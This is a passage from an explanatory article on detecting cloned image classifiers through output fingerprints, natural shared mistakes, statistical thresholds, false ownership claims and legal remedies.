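2. Send each pair to the source model and calculate the cosine distance between its two outputs. This gives one number per pair.
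3. Do the same with the suspect.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two lists of distances.

Suppose altering three photos changes the source model's output by distances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. A retrained copy might give 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, and an independent model 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. The cosine similarity to the source's distances is 0.99 for the copy and 0.51 for the independent model. The three models can use different classes because each distance is between two outputs of the same model.

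Li and colleagues tested ModelDiff on 144 pairs of related models, including copies transferred from ImageNet to classifying flowers or dogs. They counted a result as correct if the related pair scored higher than all 71 unrelated pairs. ModelDiff correctly identified 132 pairs, including every transferred copy, even those that had also been pruned. All 12 failures were extracted clones whose network design differed from the source model's. The photos didn't need to come from the source model's task, but random noise worked much worse.

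The ModelDiff paper also compares 35 models from Android apps with MobileNetV2, a public network. Models with "MobileNet" in their file names were more similar to it than the others were. This is encouraging, but a file name doesn't prove where a model came from, and the similarity doesn't show which of two models was derived from the other.

Ranking a clone above unrelated models is easier than deciding whether a single suspect is a clone. In tests by Luan and colleagues, ModelDiff found 11 of the 12 transferred copies but also flagged 28 of 60 independent models (47%), so a positive result is only weak evidence of cloning.

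Luan and colleagues' own method found 10 of the 12 with no false alarms. For each of the suspect's classes, it fits a weighted combination of the source model's log-scores to the suspect's log-score and measures the remaining error. A retrained copy should leave a smaller error than an independent model. However, their ImageNet source models had 1,000 classes, and they used 1,000 photos. With as many weights as photos, the combination can in principle fit any suspect perfectly. A tester would do better to use many more photos than the source model has classes and to measure the error on photos not used for the fitting.

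The output can change even more than this. Most of a classifier's weights are in its *backbone*, which extracts visual features, and a much smaller *head* turns those features into scores. Someone can keep the backbone and attach a new head that draws boxes around objects (object detection) or labels every pixel (segmentation). *UniReFP* is about this kind of reuse, and its method works as follows:

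1. Divide 100 training photos into ten groups of ten.
2. Adjust the pixels so that the source model finds the same few classes in all ten images of a group, while independent classifiers give ten dissimilar answers.
3. Send the images to the suspect and reduce each output to a list of the classes that appear in it, ignoring boxes and pixel positions.
4. Measure how similar the ten lists in each group are, and average over the groups.

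If a suspect model's outputs show the same objects for ten pictures that look quite different, it probably has the source model's backbone. The AUC was 1.00 on all three image collections for classifiers turned into segmentation models, and at least 0.98 for those turned into object detectors. When 70% of the backbone's weights were pruned first, the AUC for segmentation was still 0.97.

The method requires the suspect to recognise the same classes as the source model, so it wouldn't work if someone turned an animal classifier into a vehicle detector. It also failed on classifiers distilled from the source model's scores, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. On the pet classifiers, the Anna Karenina heuristic scored 0.45 and the best method, AnaFP, scored 0.73. Godinot and colleagues had used the Anna Karenina heuristic to catch 78% of clones distilled from scores, so that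 figure doesn't carry over to every task.

### Does hiding a clone cost accuracy?

Owners can take some comfort from the argument that a thief who changes a model enough to hide its origin will also ruin it. Luan and colleagues make a version of this argument, that the better a clone preserves the source model's behaviour, the easier it is to detect. Li and colleagues likewise found that more accurate copies were generally more similar to their source.

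But accuracy and similarity can come apart. Some of Li and colleagues' copies were so heavily pruned that their accuracy was poor, and ModelDiff still recognised them. In the other direction, these are the average accuracies of clones that Lukas and colleagues made from a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source model | 89.3% |
| All layers trained further | 89.6% |
| Last layer reset and all layers retrained | 87.3% |
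| 70% of weights pruned | 88.0% |
| 90% of weights pruned | 83.4% |
| Extracted with the Knockoff Nets method | 84.6% |
| Trained to resist adversarial examples | 89.8% |

The clones in the last row were not detected by the conferrable examples and were slightly more accurate than the source model, so the argument is wrong for fingerprints made from altered images.

There is no mathematical guarantee for ordinary photos either. Maho and colleagues show that two models' accuracies put no useful upper limit on the distance between them. If both models are right on 75% of photos, they could make all their mistakes on the same photos or have no mistakes in common.

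The two models' accuracies set a lower limit on their mutual-information distance. If the source model is 75% accurate and a damaged copy is 65% accurate, the distance must be at least 0.37, even if the copy repeats all the source model's mistakes. The match rate on errors avoids this problem because it doesn't count the copy's extra mistakes.

The experiments are more reassuring than the theory, at least for leaked copies. Using their best photos, Maho and colleagues still detected at least 94% of the copies within their 15% limit on lost accuracy, for every change except averaging over noise. Pruning was often self-defeating because removing just 4% of the weights across all layers pushed 24 of their 35 networks over that limit. However, Lukas and colleagues' figures show that some networks tolerate far more pruning.

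Smoothing, which averages a clone's outputs over noisy versions of each picture, is the clearest exception. At the strongest setting, 22 of the 35 networks stayed within the accuracy limit, and about one in seven smoothed clones went undetected even with the best photos. The main drawback for the operator is the extra computation, because classifying 100 noisy versions of every picture takes about 100 times as much work.

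None of these experiments included a thief who knew the tester would compare natural mistakes and tried to remove them. Godinot and colleagues list this kind of opponent as an open problem. Correcting a model's mistakes makes it more accurate, so the thief wouldn't have to lose accuracy to remove the evidence. The owner's main protection is that the thief doesn't know which photos are in the fingerprint, and would have to correct mistakes across the whole task to be sure of removing the ones on those photos.

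## Setting the threshold and deciding what a match proves

Suppose a suspect model repeats 22 of the source model's mistakes on 50 photos. Whether that is suspicious depends on how many of those mistakes an honest competitor's model would repeat, so the tester has to estimate that number before choosing a threshold.

### How often independent models share mistakes

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* found that independent ImageNet classifiers share far more mistakes than chance would produce. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) studied what makes one network's mistakes differ from another's. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then trained more networks with one thing changed each time, such as the design, the learning rate, the initial weights or the order of the photos. In one variation, the two networks shared no training photos. On 50,000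 validation photos, error consistency with the first network was about 0.7 whatever they had changed. A different design made no more difference than small random variations in the graphics card's arithmetic.

Thirteen of these networks all classified the same 48.2% of the photos correctly and misclassified the same 14.3%, or about 7,150 photos. The networks were 69% accurate on average, so if their mistakes were unrelated, all 13 would have misclassified only about one photo in four million. Nearly half of a typical network's mistakes were on photos that all 13 got wrong.

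Those figures don't show whether the networks gave the same wrong labels. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 45,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. They divided the number of mistakes two networks shared by the average number the two made, and got at least 35%. The networks were 84.5% accurate, so unrelated errors would have given about 16%, even counting different wrong labels as the same mistake. Any two training sets shared about 90% of their pictures, which may have raised the overlap in mistakes somewhat.

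A suspect's accuracy also affects how many of the source's errors it can match. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* reports that there are usually few photos that a less accurate ImageNet model gets right and a more accurate one gets wrong. A mediocre independent model will therefore be wrong on most of the photos that a very good source model gets wrong. It may give different wrong labels, but it has more chances to match than a strong independent model does.

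### Where the shared mistakes come from

Some apparent mistakes come from wrong labels in the test set. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation photos are mislabeled. If a photo of a candle is labeled "lighthouse", every good classifier will answer "candle" and seem to make the same mistake. Such photos could account for up to a fifth of the mistakes of a network that is 69% accurate, and more than half for one that is 90% accurate. The tester therefore has to check the labels more carefully when the source model is more accurate.

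But wrong labels explain only a small share of the photos that every network got wrong. Many of the others are hard in ways that people can see. Meding and colleagues compared the networks' results with eight observers' answers to questions about a sample of the photos. The networks averaged 64% accuracy on photos with a clear main subject and 37% on photos without one, and 61% when the object looked normal and 34% when its presentation was very odd. When people saw one photo that every network got right and one that every network got wrong, they could tell which was which 81% of the time. A tester can therefore find many of the worst photos by looking through the fingerprint.

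Classifiers can agree without sharing training images or labels. The network trained on separate photos agreed with the original about as much as the others did, although both sets of photos came from the same collection. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared 13 training methods on CIFAR-10 pictures whose human-made labels contained many errors. The resulting classifiers made similar mistakes even when they learned from different people's labels or used different network designs.

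Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared 24 ordinary networks with eight that had learned to represent images without labels. Error consistency was as high between the two groups as within each group. Labels still played some part, because the eight networks needed a final layer trained on labelled photos to turn their features into classes.

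Independent networks seem to fail on the same photos mainly because those photos are difficult. When Meding and colleagues removed the photos that every network got right or every network got wrong, error consistency dropped sharply, to nearly zero for many pairs. Some drop was inevitable, since they had removed photos on which all the networks agreed. But the result supports filtering the fingerprint as MOSS filters boilerplate, by dropping any mistake that most independent models make with the same wrong label. A photo that they all get wrong with different labels is still worth keeping.

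None of these experiments isolates the effect of a shared backbone, where two companies have fine-tuned the same public network. The effect is likely to be large, because most fingerprinting methods easily detect fine-tuned copies of a model. If the source model and the suspect both began as the same public network, both are fine-tuned copies of it, and a method that recognises such copies may well match them with each other.

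### Assembling a reference population

The *reference population* is the group of independent models whose similarity to the source model sets the threshold. It has to include models with the same innocent reasons to resemble the source model as the suspect might have. The tester should look for, or train, the following:

- models trained on the same public photos as the source model
- models fine-tuned from the same public network, if the source model started from one
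- models with the source model's design, because Geirhos and colleagues found that networks from the same family were somewhat more consistent with each other on average
- models about as accurate as the suspect
- recent models, if the suspect is recent

The last item is a precaution. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this also happens with image classifiers, a threshold set using old networks would be too low.

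The reference population can also include the wrong kind of variety. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested image generators, such as Imagen, as classifiers. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, ordinary classifiers made errors similar to each other's, while the generators' errors were more like people's. If a tester filled the reference population with image generators, almost any ordinary classifier would look like a clone.

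The tester can add competitors' services if there is good reason to think they are independent. A hidden clone among them would raise the threshold and make other clones harder to detect.

Averaging over the whole population can hide the models that matter most. Suppose a tester collects 60 independent models, 20 of each kind, and gets these invented results:

| Independent models | Average match rate on errors | Highest | Models at 44% or more |
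|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on other photos | 18% | 27% | 0 of 20 |
| Trained from scratch on the same photos | 26% | 38% | 0 of 20 |
| Fine-tuned from the same public network | 37% | 52% | 4 of 20 |

A suspect with a match rate of 44% (22 of 50 photos) scores higher than all 40 models trained from scratch, but its score would be unremarkable among the fine-tuned models. A tester who doesn't know how the suspect was built should compare it with the group most similar to the source model, which here is the fine-tuned models. If the suspect's makers can show that they trained it from scratch, the tester should compare it with the models trained from scratch instead, and the 44% match rate would then be evidence that it is a clone.

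The number of reference models limits how strong a conclusion can be. If *r* of *n* reference models match the source model at least as well as the suspect does, a standard estimate of how often an independent model would do so is

(r + 1) / (n + 1)

For the suspect at 44%, the estimate is 5/21, or 24%. Even if no fine-tuned model had reached 44%, it would be 1/21, or about 5%. To get it down to 1%, the tester would need 99 such models, all scoring below the suspect. The formula assumes that an innocent suspect is no different from a model drawn at random from the group, so it matters a lot which models the group contains.

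### A cutoff of 20 matches in 50

Few testers will have 99 suitable models, so many may calculate the threshold instead. In the running example, the match rate on errors was 20% for an independent model and 60% for a clone. Suppose the tester sends the suspect 50 photos that the source model gets wrong, and flags the suspect if it gives the same wrong label on at least 20 of them.

If each photo is a separate trial with the same chance *p* of a match, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution:

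P(at least 20 matches) = Σ (50 choose k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 20 to 50

With *p* = 0.2, this gives 0.09%, so the test would flag about one independent model in 1,070. With *p* = 0.6, it gives 99.86%, so the test would miss about one clone in 730. Both errors are so rare that 50 photos seem more than enough.

But the 20% was an invented figure, and the CIFAR-10 networks that Jiang and colleagues trained shared at least 35% of their mistakes. With *p* = 0.35, the same cutoff flags 27% of independent models. The tester can raise the cutoff, but then misses more clones:

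| Matches needed to flag a suspect | False alarms if independent models match on 20% | False alarms if they match on 35% | Missed clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09% | 27% | 0.14% |
| 24 | under 0.001% | 4.0% | 3.1% |
| 29 | under 0.001% | 0.07% | 33% |

In theory, sending more photos reduces both false alarms and missed clones. With 100 photos and a cutoff of 48, the false-alarm rate would be 0.5% and the share of missed clones would be 0.6%, even with the higher independent rate.

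The same uncertainty affects how much a result proves. A clone with a 60% match rate is about 200 million times as likely to produce 30 matches in 50 as an independent model with a 20% rate, but only about 640 times as likely as one with a 35% rate. The clone is about three times as likely to produce 20 matches as the independent model with a 20% rate, but the one with a 35% rate is 44 times as likely to do so as the clone. The tester should therefore report the number of matches and the reference rates, not just that the suspect was above the threshold.

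### Photos that aren't separate trials

The binomial formula also assumes that a match on one photo doesn't change the probability of a match on the next, but mistakes tend to come in groups. If a source model labels lighthouses photographed at dusk as candles, the fingerprint may contain five such photos. An independent model will probably match on all five if it has the same weakness, and will match on none if it doesn't.

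In the extreme case, the 50 photos form ten groups of five, and every model makes either all the mistakes in a group or none of them. The tester then has ten trials instead of 50, and 20 matches means four matching groups. With a 20% independent rate, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.09% to 12%, and the share of missed clones rises from 0.14% to 5.5%. With a 35% independent rate, the test flags almost half of all independent models.

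Real photos fall somewhere between these extremes. If they come in groups of *m* and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* photos are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 50 photos are worth about 17. The tester can reduce the problem by keeping one photo from each group of similar mistakes and spreading the fingerprint over many classes. When estimating uncertainty by bootstrapping, the tester should resample whole groups.

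Independent models also differ in their true match rates, and using more photos doesn't reduce that variation. Suppose these rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then about 5% of the models would reach 20 matches in 50, compared with the 0.09% calculated by assuming they all have the same 20% rate. Even with an unlimited number of photos, about 2% would have a match rate above 40%. Testers can use the software Klein and colleagues published for planning such comparisons to help choose the number of images, but they still need real models to find out how much match rates vary.

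For these reasons, the calculation is best used to decide how many photos to send. The threshold should come from the reference population's outputs on the same photos, which already reflect the shared causes of agreement.

### Most flagged suspects may be innocent

The rarer clones are among the models tested, the more of the flagged suspects are innocent. Suppose an owner checks 100 competing services, one of which is a clone, with a test that detects 80% of clones and has a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, the test flags 0.8 clones and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 independent models. The chance that a flagged model is the clone is

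0.8 / (0.8 + 4.95) = 14%

The result changes greatly if the owner already had a reason to suspect a particular service:

| Chance of a clone before the test | Chance after the test flags the suspect |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

If the owner's logs show that a competitor sent 60,000 images shortly before launching its own classifier, the chance that this classifier is a clone is probably well above 1% even before the test. The same match then supports a much stronger conclusion than it would for a service that the owner picked from a list.

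Without another reason to suspect copying, the test alone can hardly justify an accusation. If one in 100 suspects is a clone, the owner would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04% to be 95% sure that a flagged suspect is one. To show that a test is this reliable, the owner would have to run it on about 7,000 independent models without a false alarm. Luan and colleagues' detector flagged none of 60 independent models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence.

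If an independent model resembles the source model because they share a backbone, repeating the test with new photos of the same kind won't clear it. Other kinds of evidence, such as query logs or the suspect's training records, are more useful.

### What a genuine match leaves open

Even if the suspect model's outputs resemble the source model's far too closely for the two to be unconnected, the owner still has to show that the suspect came from the source and that the suspect's makers had no right to use the source.

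Similarity between two models' outputs does not show which one is the copy. Dong, Li and colleagues point out in *RAI2* that a thief can use the same test to accuse the victim. Dated evidence, such as training records or the first public release, is a better guide to which model came first than anything in the outputs.

The two models may also share mistakes because both were derived from a third. If that third model is a public network, the tester can check for this by fine-tuning it several times on other data and seeing which of the source model's mistakes the resulting models also make. The mistakes that none of them make probably arose in the source model's own training. A clone should repeat many of those, while a model that shares only the public starting point should repeat few. The tester needs to know which network the two models might have started from, and may be unable to get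 it if it is a private model that both companies bought from the same supplier.

The suspect's makers may have taken the owner's training photos instead of the model, which may also be illegal but is a different accusation. Dong and colleagues estimate model copying and photo copying separately. A network usually gives higher scores to photos it trained on than to new ones, so the suspect's scores on the owner's private photos can indicate how many of them its makers used. On a collection of small ImageNet pictures, the estimate's error was below 20% in nine cases out of ten.

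Finally, the copying may have been allowed. The suspect's operator may have bought a licence or inherited one by acquiring another company, or it may be passing its customers' images to the owner's paid service. Dong and colleagues distinguish a model's identity from its ownership. A sale or theft can change who has the model without changing its outputs.

### Accusers who choose the images dishonestly

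A dishonest accuser can easily produce an impressive match by choosing which images to report. Suppose the source model gets 2,000 of 10,000 photos wrong, and an independent suspect model repeats 20% of those mistakes. The accuser runs all 2,000 photos through the suspect, finds the 400 matches, and shows a court only 50 of them. The suspect appears to match on 50 out of 50, but it would have matched on about ten if the 50 had been chosen at random from the 2,000.

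The remedy is to make the accuser choose the images before seeing the suspect's answers. The accuser can prove this with a *commitment*, a short code computed from the images, the expected labels and the source model, and published with a date. Nobody can learn anything useful about the files from the code, but it no longer matches if the accuser later swaps even one image. For a comparison of natural mistakes, it makes sense to commit to the measure and the cutoff too, since the accuser could otherwise try several and report the best.

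Commitment isn't enough, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed by making images that would incriminate almost any model for the same task. A dishonest accuser can reverse the aim of conferrable examples and make independent models give the wrong label too:

1. Train a source model and a few independent models for the same task.
2. Alter 100 images until as many of these models as possible make the same mistake on each.
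3. Commit to the images and wait for a competitor to release a model.

The accuser doesn't have to know anything about the competitor's model, which may not exist yet. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on ten classes from ImageNet and on Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition. They compared the results with three possible thresholds, all based on honestly made images. One is the highest match rate among several independent models, another is the lowest among several clones, and the last is halfway between. For conferrable examples, these were the match rates:

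| Innocent suspect | Match with dishonest images | Highest independent model | Halfway | Lowest clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 94% | 28% | 57.5% | 87% |
| ImageNet network | 73% | 14% | 30% | 46% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 68% | 21% | 28.5% | 36% |

In the first two rows, the suspect had a different design and different training data from the accuser's model. All three suspects scored above the strictest threshold. Once the accuser had trained the models, making the images took less than 15 minutes. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with only 75% accuracy was enough to put a suspect with 86% accuracy above the halfway threshold.

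Methods that compare patterns of scores have the opposite weakness. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) altered photos to make them abnormally easy, so that every good classifier labels them correctly with very high confidence and all the scores look alike. For ModelDiff on dog breeds, this cut the distance between the source model and an independent model from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. Shao and colleagues conclude that Zest and SAC are vulnerable too, but the evidence for Zest is weaker. Its distance for independent models fell from 0.177 to 0.114, still above the 0.095 average for real copies, so a strict enough threshold could still have avoided flagging the independent model as a copy.

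### Remedies

The best protection against dishonest images is to check them on a reference population of independent models. A judge, or an expert working for one, can run the accuser's images through several such models. If the test flags these models as clones too, the images are worthless as evidence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend this check. The CIFAR-10 images in the table would almost certainly fail it, because the accuser made them to fool independent models.

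An accuser who can submit many claims might learn how the judge's models behave and make images that do not fool them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for each. Without a dated commitment, the accuser can also query the suspect first and then make images that fool only the suspect and the accuser's own model. The claim would look sound because the judge's models would classify those images correctly. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no model with a dated commitment.

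The judge can choose the images instead. The owner commits to the source model alone, and nobody prepares a fingerprint unless there is a dispute. This saves work, since most owners will never accuse anyone. It is particularly simple with natural mistakes. The judge collects new photos, runs the source model on them and sends the ones it gets wrong to the suspect. The owner has to let the judge use the source model, but doesn't have to reveal it to the competitor.

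Shao and colleagues build the fingerprint around a signature, a string of plus and minus ones that the owner picks in advance. The owner alters the images until the source model's outputs match it. The judge then compares the suspect's outputs with the signature instead of the source model's outputs. Making an image easy no longer helps a dishonest accuser, because agreeing with the source model isn't the same as reproducing the signature. In their tests, no false claim succeeded, and the method recognised every copy without flagging any independent models. Those tests covered only the attacks they thought of, and someone may find a better one.

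Dong and colleagues propose registering models with a trusted third party, much as software companies can deposit a program with a copyright office. The owner registers a code for the model before any dispute. If the owner complains, the third party queries the suspect itself, without warning its operator, and estimates how similar the models are. If both sides have registered and their models match, whoever registered first wins the dispute.

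Registration settles which model is the copy only if the real owner registers first. An employee who took an unregistered model from the company and registered it the next day would have the earlier registration, and so the better claim. Registration also shows only that someone had the model on a certain date, not that they built it. An owner should therefore register a model before many people have access to it, and keep the training records in case someone challenges the registration.

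Nobody has to follow such a procedure yet. Shao and colleagues include a third-party verifier in their scheme but note that the law lacks mature provisions for one.

### The law on training from another model's outputs

As of 2026, the law is clearer about stolen weights than about extraction. In the Douyin case, the Beijing court used competition law against a company that had copied the model itself. Taking weights from a company's servers may also violate trade secret and computer intrusion laws.

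Someone can train a clone on the answers from a public service without breaking into any system. Copyright is unlikely to help the owner much, because a label such as "lighthouse" is too short to protect and a confidence score is just a number. United States trade secret law generally allows reverse engineering, although it is unclear how far that covers a customer who has agreed not to do it. Owners therefore rely mainly on their terms of service, which often forbid customers to use the outputs to build a competing model. These terms bind the customer who accepted them, but not necessarily another company that later obtains the clone.

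The public disputes about training on another model's outputs concern language models. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. It is unclear how courts would treat the same conduct with an image classifier, where each output is only a label or a list of scores.
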